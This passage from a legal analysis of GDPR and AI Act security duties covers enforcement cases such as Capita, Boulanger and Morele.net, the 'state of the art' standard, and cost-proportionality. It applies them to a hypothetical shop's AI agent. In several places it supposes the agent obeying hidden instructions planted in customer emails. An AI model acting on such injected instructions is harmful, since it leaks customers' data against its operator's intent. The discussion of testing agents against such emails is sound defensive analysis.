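| Weak authentication | France Travail, Free, Loire hospital, French local authorities; alleged against Boulanger |
| Access wider than the task | Capita, France Travail; alleged against Boulanger |
| Abnormal activity that nobody noticed or acted on | Capita, France Travail, Free, Loire hospital, Miljödata; alleged against Boulanger |
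| Safeguards planned but not applied | France Travail, Capita in part |
| Supplier or partner left unchecked | French local authorities; alleged against Boulanger |

Weak authentication is the easiest failure for an authority to prove, because a system either required a second factor or did not. It is also the failure that applies least directly to AI agents. The furniture shop needs a second factor to protect the accounts of the staff who configure its agent, but this cannot stop the agent from following a hidden instruction in a customer's email, because the agent is already logged in when it reads the email.

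The criticism of giving an account more access than its task requires applies almost unchanged to agents. In the French and British cases, wide access determined how much an intruder could take. A Cap Emploi adviser needed the files of the people they were helping, but the account opened far more. At Boulanger, the rapporteur said, each regional delivery platform could consult the entire national database. The intruder at Capita took over a service account, which is even closer to an agent's account because software uses it to do its work. It had administrator rights across an entire section of the network. Microsoft's guidance, which the ICO cited, recommends starting such accounts with the rights of an ordinary user and adding only what the application requires. A shop that lets its agent open every customer record would have trouble explaining why that recommendation should not apply to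 the agent's account.

The most common failure, not noticing abnormal activity, takes two forms. At France Travail and Free, the means of detection were inadequate. Capita's software detected the intruder almost at once, but the people and procedures behind it failed. The ICO accepted that Capita had tools to detect malware and raise alerts, but held that these are effective only if somebody responds within a reasonable time. An organisation that buys monitoring for an agent but assigns nobody to watch it would be in Capita's position.

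An organisation can sometimes detect this kind of activity from the number of requests alone. The attacker at Boulanger sent more than 280,000 requests to download data and nobody noticed, according to PURR. *Italy fines Wind Tre €1.7m over breaches that exposed 365,000 customers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that payment data of 41,359 customers leaked after callers posed as technical support and two million requests were sent through an API, the interface through which one program asks another for data. Agents also use APIs and make many legitimate requests, so the organisation must first measure an agent's normal workload and then set a limit that reflects it.

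The evidence on known weaknesses is strong but comes mainly from one detailed decision, on Capita, which had test reports describing the method the intruder probably used. The Danish court judgment on the region with the health database is further evidence, because an earlier breach of the same type had served as a warning. The Boulanger case may be another example. Password-stealing software on an employee's home computer had compromised one of the shared accounts weeks before the leak, and Boulanger had not withdrawn the account's access. PURR does not report whether the company knew about the theft, which probably matters because ignoring a warning is worse than never receiving one.

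Plans that an organisation never carried out can count against it. France Travail had shown in its impact assessments that it understood the risk. Capita was developing a tool to manage administrator accounts, and in September 2022 its security team had asked for more money to improve its response to alerts. The company approved the money in January 2023, two months before the attack. These documents proved that Capita knew about the problem. A missing risk assessment is also a sign of negligence, so organisations are not safer if they write nothing down. It is safer to put the most important safeguards in place before the system starts, and to record a reason and a date for each safeguard that has to wait.

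Data protection authorities have so far said less about suppliers, although this may soon change. *Votre mairie protège-t-elle bien vos données ?* (Loupia, 2026) lists overly broad supplier access among the failings of the French local authorities, along with remote access without a second factor. The Boulanger case would be a much more detailed precedent. Boulanger's customer data were on a delivery subcontractor's servers, protected by four-character passwords, with no lockout after failed attempts, no record of who had logged in, and shared user accounts. Boulanger expected the subcontractor to delete data after 90 days and to hold about 300,000 customer accounts, but the platform held 20 million because the subcontractor kept them for functions Boulanger had not ordered.

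The rapporteur criticised Boulanger for relying mainly on its contracts and on the options it had chosen in the software. PURR reports only two audits in eight years, in 2018 and 2021, whereas the rapporteur considered one a year necessary. If the committee agrees, an organisation that rents an AI agent could not show that its security is adequate just by citing a contract clause. It would have to check periodically what data the supplier actually stores, for how long, and who can access it.

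Authorities can also fine the supplier. The ICO penalised Capita's pensions subsidiary as a processor, while noting that its clients also had security duties. Sweden's authority has fined the supplier Miljödata and is still reviewing two municipalities and a region, according to Rijo. Those three cases could show how much a customer must do to check a supplier whose security fails.

### When a breach does not lead to a fine

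Decisions that clear an organisation after a breach get much less attention than fines, and authorities have less reason to explain them at length. The best-documented example is the savings bank in the *Land Hessen* case, which avoided any corrective measure partly because it had sound access rules and reacted promptly.

The Capita decision shows where the ICO was willing to accept a company's choices. The ICO considered the one-hour target for alerts reasonable and accepted that testing the whole network at once might not be feasible. It also accepted that Capita could not test every system, provided that it tested those with a lot of sensitive data or applied the lessons from other tests to them. The ICO asked for tiers of administrator accounts "or equivalent", which allows a different technical solution. Capita failed on these points because it had neither the usual measure nor a substitute.

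The ICO found that protection for administrator accounts was missing from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to 31 March 2023. There was no intruder for almost all of that time, so the infringement was the missing measure, and the attack only led the ICO to discover it. The same reasoning should also protect an organisation whose measures were appropriate on the day of the attack, which is consistent with the Bulgarian judgment. An organisation has the best chance of showing that its measures were appropriate if it can give a specific reason for each choice, such as an alternative control or a recent test, and show that the control was working when the attack came.

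If Capita had isolated the device within the hour, the data would probably have stayed on its systems. The missing tiers would still have been an infringement, but the ICO would have had much less harm to punish and might never have opened an investigation.

### Who gets into the record

That last possibility is the main weakness of the record. The GDPR requires organisations to report most personal data breaches, and people complain when their data leak, so authorities spend much of their time on organisations that have had a breach. They see little of organisations that have equally poor security but have been lucky, or of those whose good security stopped an attack and left them with nothing to report.

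This makes it risky to read the recurring failures as causes. Suppose that 60% of all online shops let staff log in with only a password, and so do 60% of the shops that report a break-in. The missing second factor would then appear in most decisions, even though it made no difference to which shops suffered a break-in. To find out whether it did make a difference, a researcher would need to know how common the weakness is among shops that never reported one, and the decisions don't contain that information.

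The problem is smaller when forecasting what authorities will regard as inadequate, because the decisions are direct evidence of that. They are much weaker evidence of what is adequate. An organisation that avoids all six failures has avoided the usual reasons for a fine, but no authority has confirmed that its security is appropriate. The decisions also cannot show how likely a fine is, since nobody knows how many organisations with the same weaknesses have escaped notice.

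Authorities do not need a leak or an attack to find a security measure inadequate. On 12 November 2026, CNIL fined a company €5 million, the largest known security fine of late 2026. CNIL's *Conservation des mots de passe clients en clair* explains that the authority inspected the company after receiving a tip about how it stored customers' passwords and the answers to their security questions. The company kept the passwords in readable form. Holzhofer's *5 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Unternehmen* (2026) adds that the company had also stored data for years, so the amount does not reflect the passwords alone. LeMagIT also mentions targeted inspections among CNIL's methods in 2026. If more authorities carry out such inspections, the record of cases will become more representative.

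Hindsight is a separate danger, because warning signs look clearer once people know how an incident ended. In the Capita decision, the penetration tests, the monthly figures on unanswered alerts and the official British guidance of February 2018 on stopping intruders from spreading all existed before the attack, so hindsight cannot have altered them. A consultant's report on Capita's security is more open to hindsight because it dates from March 2024, a year after the attack, but the ICO used it only as context.

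Two of the ICO's other arguments are easier to criticise. During the recovery, Capita installed a Microsoft tool that sets up the basis for tiers of administrator accounts, and the ICO inferred that the company could have done so earlier. Companies can do many things in an emergency that they would not have prioritised the week before, although the penetration testers had already recommended this change. The ICO also thought that the alert should have had the highest priority because of the malware behind it. Capita had not recognised the malware when the alert came in, but the ICO said that well-configured software would have recognised it and raised the priority automatically. This point makes little difference, because Capita missed even the lower-priority target by 57 hours.

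Hindsight is a greater risk with AI agents. An investigator who has read the hidden instruction in an email can easily say that the agent should have ignored it, and will be tempted to conclude that the shop obviously needed every control that would have stopped that email. It is fairer to ask whether the shop had tested its agent against hidden instructions in general, and what it did with the results.

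### Differences between countries

The size of a fine depends heavily on the country and the organisation. Enforcement Tracker's *FREE MOBILE* page ranks the company's €27 million fine 27th among 3,072 GDPR fines in its database and ninth among 74 from France. France accounts for about 2% of the fines but a third of the 27 largest. These figures cover every kind of infringement, but only fines that have become public. They suggest that CNIL imposes few fines and some very large ones, but they cannot show whether it is stricter about security.

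Dividing fines by the number of people affected gives a different picture.

| Organisation | Country | Fine | People affected | Fine per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind Tre | Italy | €1.7 million | 365,000 | €4.66 |
| Capita | UK | £14 million | 6.66 million | £2.10 |
| Free and Free Mobile | France | €42 million | 24 million contracts | €1.75 per contract |
| Loire hospital | France | €500,000 | 524,867 | €0.95 |
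| Miljödata | Sweden | SEK 1.8 million | 2.2 million | SEK 0.82, under €0.10 |

On this measure Italy was stricter with Wind Tre than France was with Free, although the French fine was almost 25 times as large. The comparison is rough because authorities consider an organisation's finances, the sensitivity of the data and the gravity of the failure, and because the fines on Free and Free Mobile also covered other infringements. Five cases are far too few to rank countries, but the results vary so much that the number of people affected is not a reliable guide to the size of a fine.

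Fines also vary widely within France. CNIL fined local authorities and one other public body between €3,000 and €20,000, according to Loupia. The failings included remote access without a second login factor, as they did at the hospital that paid €500,000. The same missing control can therefore lead to a fine of a few thousand euros for a small town and a hundred times as much for a larger organisation.

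The authorities agree much more closely on what counts as a failure than on how large the fine should be. French and British officials both objected to accounts that gave access to more data than the work required, and to monitoring that failed to stop an intruder in time. They agree partly because these cases were so serious. Four-character passwords and a 58-hour delay are easy to condemn in any country. The decisions offer little guidance on harder cases, where an organisation had a reasonable control but the authority would have preferred a better one.

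## What counts as the state of the art?

An authority that criticises a reasonable control because a better one existed has to show how good controls could have been at the time. Article 32 of the GDPR calls this the "state of the art". In law, the phrase means a level of protection that an organisation could actually have obtained. This excludes methods that exist only in a laboratory, even though everyday English might call the newest of them state of the art.

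Article 32 requires organisations to take the state of the art into account, but not to adopt it in every case. The furniture shop may choose a control weaker than the best available if little can go wrong, but it has to know what the best one is and be able to explain its choice.

### Three levels from a nuclear case

German lawyers place the state of the art on a three-level scale that comes from a dispute about a nuclear reactor. In 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of "existing scientific knowledge and technology". An administrative court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology. It referred the question to Germany's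 Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

The court compared three phrases that a legislature can use. If a law refers to generally recognised technical rules, an authority only has to find out what most practitioners think, but those rules lag behind new technology. "State of the art" avoids this lag because a method can qualify before it is generally recognised and confirmed in practice, but authorities and courts find it harder to establish the relevant facts. The Atomic Energy Act went further and referred to scientific knowledge itself.

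The examples in this table all concern how staff log in to a customer database. They are illustrations and do not come from the judgment.

| Level | What a method needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Most practitioners accept it, and it has worked for years | A personal password, with a lockout after several failed attempts |
| State of the art | It is on the market and is among the most effective methods there | A second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone |
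| Existing science and research | Researchers have shown that it can work, but nobody has tested it in everyday use | A login method that exists only as a university prototype |

So many organisations now use a second login factor that it is arguably moving down to the lowest level. It remains just as necessary, and an authority can criticise its absence more easily because it no longer has to prove that an advanced method was available.

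The Federal Constitutional Court also explained that a legislature might choose such an open phrase because rigid safety rules would hold back technical development and make people less safe, so some legal uncertainty is tolerable. But the court acknowledged that this leaves authorities and courts with the difficulty of deciding what the phrase specifically requires. The GDPR involves the same trade-off, and part of the difficulty falls on the shop because it cannot look up the required level in the law.

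The scale is only a guide to EU law, because the CJEU does not have to follow a German court's vocabulary. The remarks about the state of the art in the Kalkar case were also incidental, since the case concerned the strictest phrase on the scale.

### A standard that moves

The EU's data protection authorities have nevertheless borrowed from the Kalkar decision. A footnote in the EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) suggests it as a possible basis for an objective definition, under which the state of the art would be the technology that exists in the market and is most effective in achieving the objective. The guidelines, which do not bind courts, interpret Article 25, but they point out that Article 32 uses the same term, so the same reading probably applies to security.

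The EDPB treats the state of the art as a concept that changes over time. Controllers must keep up with technological advances, including those that create new risks. A measure that was once adequate may become inadequate even if it hasn't changed, and a controller that fails to notice may be in breach of Article 25. An agent's defences could become inadequate within months if attackers find a new way to hide instructions in ordinary emails.

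The term also covers organisational measures such as training, internal policies and the management of IT security. According to the guidelines, poor organisation can completely undermine good technology. If the shop's software holds every email with an attachment for approval, but the employees who approve them have never learned how to recognise a suspicious one, the approval procedure is outdated even though the software is advanced.

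Article 25 does not require any particular measure, but the chosen measures must work for the processing in question. The EDPB suggests that controllers demonstrate this with figures they choose themselves, such as the percentage of false alarms or missed detections. The shop could send its agent a set of test emails with hidden instructions every month and record how many it obeys, which would be better evidence of its level of protection than a product brochure.

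### How experts grade a measure

The guidelines do not rank individual products or methods. TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, tries to do so in a guide it has published in English with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the 2023 edition, Bartels, Barth and colleagues cover 30 technical topics, from passwords to network segmentation, and 12 organisational ones. They define the state of the art as the best performance available on the market for achieving the legal security objective.

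They grade each technical measure on two scales: how widely experts recognise it and how well proven it is in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each Kalkar level, and respondents must give reasons for their choices. Each answer is worth a number of points, and the average determines the measure's position on a chart. IT security experts then review the submission anonymously, and a panel discusses the results and can reject the submission.

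In their account, a measure normally passes through the levels in order. It starts in research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and becomes one of the generally accepted rules as its use spreads. Experts may eventually stop recognising it, for example because attackers have broken it or the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Organisations should then stop using it, even if it is still on sale.

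The sources disagree about how much proof a new measure needs. Bartels and colleagues say a measure can become state of the art on the day it reaches the market, yet their criteria for products include successful testing in practice. *Standardization and the state of the art*, by KAN, a German commission that deals with occupational safety in technical standards, quotes two German safety ordinances that call for advanced methods, and especially for comparable ones that have succeeded in practice. The Constitutional Court did not require practical confirmation. A sensible middle position is that a measure must be available and backed by some evidence that it works, but need not be common. Without the evidence requirement, any supplier could raise the legal standard by launching a product and advertising it well.

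TeleTrusT's *State of the art* is at risk of bias because many of its contributors work for companies that sell security products or advise on them. Anonymous review reduces this risk but may not remove it, because the reviewers come from the same industry. The guide does not assess whether a measure is economical, which depends on the individual case. It describes itself as a starting point that does not replace an individual assessment.

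TeleTrusT's guide to the state of the art in IT security is not binding, but auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to it, according to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025). TeleTrusT aims to publish a new version every two years, and Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide 'State of the Art in IT Security'* (2025) describes the latest as completely revised and expanded. A two-year interval is reasonable for encryption or backups but long for AI agents, and the 2023 edition has no chapter on agents.

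### How an authority proves the level

In practice, regulators combine several kinds of evidence, and official guidance is usually the easiest to use. CNIL judged France Travail's login rules against CNIL's own recommendation, and the ICO cited British guidance that was available five years before Capita's breach. Such guidance shows that a method existed and that the organisation could have known about it.

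Technical standards are useful in a similar way, but they can be out of date. According to KAN, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered standards from DIN, the German standards body, particularly suitable for finding out what the relevant professionals thought necessary for safety in a 1988 decision. Ten years later, the same court pointed out that such a standard may also lag behind accepted practice. The EDPB says that recognised standards may indicate the state of the art, but the controller has to verify that they fit its own processing. Complying with a standard therefore helps the shop only as far as the standard covers the risk that materialised.

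Manufacturers' advice can also establish the state of the art, as Microsoft's guidance on service accounts helped to do in the Capita case. A manufacturer's warning that a product is no longer safe would probably be even stronger evidence, because an organisation using it would struggle to argue that experts still recognised it.

Common practice in a sector is stronger evidence against an organisation than for it. The ICO relied on common practice to defend judging Capita against the company's own target for alerts. A company that falls well below common practice has no good excuse. But a company that matches it has shown only that it follows the generally accepted rules, and its whole sector may be behind the state of the art. If most online shops let their agents open every customer record, that would show that the practice is widespread, but not that better permissions were unavailable.

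Authorities can also ask an expert. Whether they must do so was the main question in a Polish case that has lasted since 2019.

### Morele.net and the missing expert

In 2018 someone broke into the systems of the Polish online retailer Morele.net and obtained data on about 2.2 million people. Poland's data protection authority, UODO, fined the company for inadequate security. During the proceedings, Morele.net asked UODO to obtain an expert opinion on the security standards of online retailers of similar size and type, and on whether its own measures met them. UODO refused and made the assessment itself. UODO's *Court dismissed an appeal against the decision of the President* (2020) reports that a Warsaw court accepted this approach. The Supreme Administrative Court later did not accept it.

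| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2019 | UODO fines Morele.net PLN 2,830,410 |
| 3 September 2020 | The Voivodeship Administrative Court in Warsaw upholds the fine |
| 9 February 2023 | The Supreme Administrative Court overturns it |
| 17 January 2024 | UODO fines the company again, this time PLN 3,819,960 |
| 16 September 2024 | The Warsaw court upholds the second fine |

UODO's president, Jan Nowak, protested against the 2023 ruling in an open dispute with the president of the Supreme Administrative Court. His letter (Nowak, 2023) is an interested party's account, but it quotes the judgment at length. The court doubted that UODO had the specialist knowledge to assess security at a company of this size, or had handled similar cases. It also gave little weight to the staff's long experience because they had gained it under the old law, which in the court's view had nothing like Article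 32. The court therefore considered UODO's assessment arbitrary and held that it should have granted the request for an expert.

Nowak replied that UODO and its predecessor had inspected IT systems for nearly 25 years. He added that if experience from before the GDPR was worthless, no outside expert in Poland could have been qualified in 2019 either. This is a good objection, because encryption and login security did not change when the GDPR began to apply. His other main argument, that the ruling violated UODO's independence, is less convincing, since an independent authority can still be required to give technical reasons that a court can check.

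UODO did not appoint an expert the second time either. It wrote an internal analysis of the company's security and added it to the case file so that Morele.net could respond. UODO's *The President of the Personal Data Protection Office again fined Morele.net company* (2024) lists the findings. The company had not encrypted some of the data, had no two-factor login, and had not analysed the risk of people logging in from a public network. It could not monitor network traffic or react to unusual activity, and was not sure whether anyone had stolen data, or which data. Morele.net accused the employees who wrote the analysis of bias and wanted UODO to exclude them. UODO refused, because by that argument none of its employees could have worked on the case.

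UODO read the 2023 judgment as allowing it either to appoint an expert or to set out its own analysis in a document. Morele.net objected in *Morele.net's Statement Regarding the UODO Communication* that the authority had again failed to appoint an expert and so had not corrected the main irregularity. The passages that Nowak quotes from the judgment favour the company, since the court wrote that UODO should have granted the request for an expert. But the Warsaw court sided with UODO. According to UODO's *The Voivodeship Administrative Court dismissed the complaint Morele.net against the decision* (2024), the Warsaw court found that the authority had reconsidered the request, had given sufficient reasons for refusing it, and had competent staff. The CJEU's refusal to make expert reports compulsory in the Bulgarian case also supports UODO's position, though that ruling concerned only damages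 claims.

Morele.net announced a further appeal in *Morele.net Comments on UODO Communication*. As of early December 2026, no ruling is known, so the Supreme Administrative Court has not yet confirmed that an internal analysis is enough.

The case does not show that Polish courts generally distrust UODO's technical judgment. Chambers' *DPA decisions imposing administrative fines annulled* groups it with a fine of over PLN 4.9 million on the energy company Fortum, which a Warsaw court had also annulled. But the Supreme Administrative Court set that annulment aside in March 2026, according to UODO's *The controller and the processor are responsible for the processing* (2026).

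Morele.net won its case in 2023, but the authority then imposed a second fine 35% higher than the first. A court can overturn a decision because the technical proof was weak, but that does not establish that the security was adequate, and the authority may start again with better evidence. The 2023 judgment could matter more in early cases about AI agents, because a company could argue that the authority's staff have experience with databases and networks but have never assessed an agent. The authority's best answer would be to write an analysis that identifies the controls available at the time and explains why they suit this agent, and to give the company a chance to reply.

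### "Generally acknowledged" in the AI Act

The AI Act adds "generally acknowledged" to the phrase "state of the art". Under Article 8, high-risk AI systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" on AI and related technologies. No court has yet interpreted this wording.

On one reading, the added words lower the required level to settled practice. They resemble the "generally recognised" rules at the bottom of the Kalkar scale, which the Constitutional Court distinguished from the state of the art because the state of the art does not require general recognition. A new control that had impressed a few specialists would not count until the profession had accepted it. Companies would gain some certainty, and authorities would have an easier task because they would only have to establish the majority opinion.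 But because AI changes so fast, the required level could stay well below what the best products offer.

The other reading is that the words change little. EU product law, on which the AI Act builds, already used them. KAN quotes the "Blue Guide", the handbook on EU product rules in which the Commission assumes that harmonised standards reflect the "generally acknowledgeable state of the art". The Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, also product law, sets a demanding test for the state of the art: manufacturers must use the most effective technical means generally available on the market at a reasonable cost, but not solutions still in development. This is close to the EDPB's definition. If the drafters took the phrase from product law, they probably did not intend to choose the lowest level of a German scale.

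Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski (2025), in *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation*, studied qualifying words of this kind in five EU laws, including the GDPR but not the AI Act. They think such words can tighten or relax a duty, but warn against reading too much into them.

The second reading is more persuasive, partly because acknowledgement is different from adoption. Bartels and colleagues grade recognition by experts separately from proof in practice. A control that experts widely agree works could reasonably count as "generally acknowledged" even if few companies have bought it. The phrase would then exclude only methods whose value experts still dispute. Both readings lead to the same result for old and well-known controls, such as narrow permissions, but they differ for new controls already on sale, including many designed specifically for agents.

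The lower reading would mainly help a provider that sells an agent but never handles the customers' data itself. It would not help the furniture shop much, because the shop's agent still has to meet Article 32 of the GDPR, which lacks the added words.

### Which date counts?

The state of the art changes over time, so an authority has to choose a date at which to assess it. It could choose the day the organisation bought the system, the day of the incident or the day of its own decision, and the choice may change the outcome.

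Under the GDPR, regulators assess the state of the art as of the date of the processing under review. Article 25 applies both when the controller decides how to process data and during the processing. The EDPB counts buying software as part of the first stage, so the shop must compare the available products before it signs a contract. After that, it must keep reviewing its own measures and those of its processors. If the agent leaks data, the regulator asks whether the shop's controls were appropriate on the day of the leak. It may also look at the period before the leak, as the ICO did with Capita.

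Suppose the shop starts using its agent in March. In June the supplier tells its customers about a new setting that limits the agent to one customer record per email. A leak happens in November, and in January another company launches a better product. The authority should fault the shop for not using the June setting, which it had five months to switch on, but should ignore the January product. If the supplier had announced the setting two days before the leak, the shop would have a much better defence, because even a careful organisation needs time to test a change.

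Evidence from after an incident needs the same care. UODO noted that Morele.net introduced several monitoring tools only after the attack, and thought these tools would have allowed the company to detect the intruder earlier. This criticism is fair if comparable tools were available in 2018, but the later purchase does not prove that they were.

According to UODO's *The controller should regularly assess and test the security measures in place* (2026), the Polish Supreme Administrative Court has confirmed that controllers have had to assess and test their security measures regularly since the GDPR took effect. An organisation therefore cannot rely on a test from the week its system went live. The case concerned a breach at the telecoms company Virgin Mobile that affected more than 114,000 customers and led to proceedings in 2019.

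The AI Act does not clearly set a date for judging the state of the art. A provider must ensure a high-risk system meets the requirements before putting it on the market, which suggests that an authority should judge the original design by the state of the art on that day. But the Act also requires risk management throughout the system's life, so a provider could hardly ignore a serious weakness that became known a year later. Authorities will most likely judge the design by the state of the art when the system went on the market, and updates, warnings and monitoring by the state of the art at later dates.

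Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR also has no exception for older systems that nobody has significantly modified. The EDPB expects controllers to review and maintain even systems that are older than the GDPR. A shop could therefore keep using an old credit-scoring agent that is outside the AI Act's high-risk rules and still have to bring the agent's security up to date. If the supplier no longer updates the agent, the shop can reduce the agent's access to data or add newer controls around it. If neither gives appropriate protection, the shop has to stop using the agent.

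## How far do cost and proportionality limit what is required?

A control can be available and well tested and still cost more than it is worth. European law allows for this through proportionality, the principle that a duty or penalty must suit its aim and go no further than the aim requires. It covers three issues that are easy to confuse: whether a measure costs too much for the risk it removes, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether a penalty is too high. An organisation can lose on one issue but win on another, as when a German court found that the telecoms company 1&1 could easily have protected its customers' data better, yet cut its fine by more than 90%.

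### What counts as too expensive

Cost is one of the factors in Article 32 of the GDPR. Under a passage of the preamble that the CJEU quoted in the Bulgarian case, it is weighed "in relation to the risks and the nature of the personal data". An authority therefore compares the cost of a measure with the risk it addresses and does not consider the organisation's profits. For example, €10,000 could be too much to spend on protecting a mailing list of first names but a small amount for protecting the order histories of 50,000 customers.

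Article 25 also mentions cost, which under the EDPB's guidelines includes staff time as well as money. The guidelines allow a controller to choose a less expensive measure if it is still effective, but a controller may not use inability to pay as an excuse. Article 24 does not mention cost.

The CJEU used a stricter-sounding phrase in the Bulgarian judgment when it wrote that measures must be intended to avoid breaches "in so far as it is at all possible". The phrase probably describes a high starting point rather than ruling out considerations of cost, because the same judgment includes cost in the second stage of the test. A controller may stop short of that starting point if it can show that a further measure would cost too much for the risk.

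In the known cases, authorities needed only a sentence or two on cost, because the missing measures were cheap. In its report for 2020, the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, LfD Niedersachsen, describes an online shop that ran on outdated software. The manufacturer had warned against using it and had stopped issuing security updates by 2014 at the latest. Attackers could type database commands into the shop's input fields and could have obtained every customer's login details. The shop had scrambled the passwords with a method that an attacker could quickly reverse. The authority held that an update is usually enough to close such gaps, and that the cost of buying and installing it is in principle not disproportionate. The company accepted a fine of €65,500.

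The ICO reached a similar conclusion about British Airways, where an attacker gained access to data on more than 400,000 customers in 2018. WiredGov's *ICO fines British Airways £20m for data breach* reproduces the ICO's statement that none of the missing measures would have involved excessive cost or technical barriers. These measures included narrower access rights, simulated attacks and a second login factor, and some were available in the Microsoft operating system the airline already used.

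1&1's call centre identified callers by name and date of birth alone, to make things easy for customers. According to Clifford Chance's *German court slashes GDPR fine in a clear rejection* (2021), the Regional Court of Bonn held that the company could easily have asked for a customer number or contract details, and had had the time and resources to do so. An extra question at the start of a call would have inconvenienced customers only slightly.

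Regulators have fined small organisations less, but have not exempted them. Germany's federal data protection authority fined the telecoms provider Rapidata €10,000 for failing to appoint a data protection officer despite several requests. Drimalski's *Datenschutz NEWS* (2019) quotes the authority as saying it took into account that Rapidata was a micro-enterprise. That case did not concern security, but the French towns that lacked login controls also paid only a few thousand euros.

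These decisions make it fairly easy to predict how an authority would treat cheap controls on an agent, such as narrow permissions. They are much less useful for predicting how it would treat expensive ones, such as employees who watch the agent day and night. The ICO accepted that Capita might not be able to test its whole network at once, but there is no known decision in which an authority admitted that a measure would have prevented a serious leak and excused its absence because of the cost.

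### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. The furniture shop's agent can reach 50,000 customer records. The shop estimates a 4% chance each year that all of them will leak, and that a leak would do €40 of harm to each person, or €2 million in total. The expected harm is therefore €80,000 a year. A new control would cut the chance to 1% and the expected harm to €20,000 a year, a reduction of €60,000.

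| | Cheaper control | Dearer control |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | €25,000 | €200,000 |
| Expected harm avoided per year | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Result | Benefit exceeds cost by €35,000 | Cost exceeds benefit by €140,000 |

If both controls are available and work equally well, the shop can buy the cheaper one, because Article 32 requires a level of security, not a particular product. If only the more expensive one is available, an accountant would reject it, but a court might not.

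One reason is that an average can hide severe harm. Suppose a leak would not affect 49,900 of the customers but would do €20,000 of harm to each of the other 100, for example by revealing a woman's new address to a violent former husband. The total is still €2 million, the average €40, and the control still appears to be worth €60,000 a year. But the CJEU requires courts to consider how severe the consequences are for people's rights and freedoms. Serious harm to 100 people calls for more protection than a minor nuisance to 50,000, even if the totals are equal.

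The sum also treats the shop's money and the customers' harm as interchangeable, even though the shop keeps the €200,000 it saves by not buying the control and the customers bear the extra risk.

Finally, the result depends on the yearly risk, which nobody knows. The 4% figure can't be calculated from the agent's history, because it has been in use for only six months. If the true figure were 12%, the control would avoid €220,000 of expected harm, and even the more expensive version would pass. A court would have good reason to distrust an estimate the shop made after seeing the price.

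Negligence law has long dealt with the same problem. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) lists four factors that common-law courts consider: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions cost, and how much they reduce the usefulness of the activity. Courts rarely put exact numbers on these factors. They look for precautions that are obviously too light or too heavy for the risk. The fourth factor explains why the speed limit isn't 5 km/h. For the shop, it would count against requiring an employee to approve every reply if customers then had to wait two days for an answer. Article 32 does not list usefulness, but a court could consider it as part of the purposes of the processing.

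Under this approach, the shop clearly has to buy the €25,000 control. The €200,000 control costs more than three times its estimated benefit, and the shop could probably do without it if the records contain only names and furniture orders. If some records mention illnesses or secret addresses, the shop should not rely on this cost-benefit calculation.

### When is the remaining risk acceptable?

Even with the new control, a 1% chance of a leak remains each year. This is the residual risk, the risk left after all measures have been taken. The GDPR does not explicitly say when this risk is acceptable. The AI Act has a test for this, but only for high-risk systems, so it matters to the shop only if its agent decides who may pay in instalments.

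Article 9(5) of the Act requires the provider to reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, the provider must add suitable controls. It must also inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. The residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no numerical limit for acceptable risk. The provider makes the first judgement, and a market surveillance authority may later disagree.

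The wording is a compromise. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from EU law on medical devices. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued that this left no room for cost and gave providers no way of knowing when they had done enough, because they could always add another measure. In 2010 the Commission had objected to an international standard for medical devices that allowed manufacturers to weigh cost. The bodies that certify such devices then complained that they no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Manufacturers still considered cost but hid it by keeping their economic analysis in a separate document, as some consultants advised.

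The European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" instead, and wanted the residual risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable. The final Act adopted the first change but not the word "reasonably". It is therefore still unclear whether a provider may reject a feasible measure because of its cost.

Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, applies a principle from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), to the Act. It divides risks into three zones. Risks in the top zone are too high to be allowed, and those in the bottom zone are low enough to need no further reduction. An organisation must keep reducing risks in the middle zone until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk it would achieve. Teichmann places the Act's prohibited practices in the top zone, high-risk systems in the middle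 and most other AI systems at the bottom.

ALARP lets the shop reject a control only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The shop would therefore have to buy a control that cost €70,000, and probably one that cost €100,000, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test would let it reject any that cost more than €60,000. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that some British safety guidance raises the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit as the risk increases. They recommended ALARP to the EU legislature as a compromise, partly because it suits AI systems, whose failures may be unlikely but very grave.

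The principle is a good way to forecast how authorities will read Article 9(5), because it gives providers a stopping point and still favours safety, but it isn't the law. Teichmann treats "as far as possible", which the Act still uses in Article 15, as equivalent to ALARP, but the Commission had rejected that equivalence for medical devices. "Technically feasible" also refers to engineering, not money. Teichmann's better argument is that Article 9(4) calls for an "appropriate balance" in implementing the measures, which suggests that a provider needn't pursue every small improvement at any price.

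Neither article reduces acceptability to a calculation. Teichmann thinks that bias amounting to systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable however hard the provider tried to remove it, because it conflicts with a fundamental right. The acceptable level also falls as the state of the art advances.

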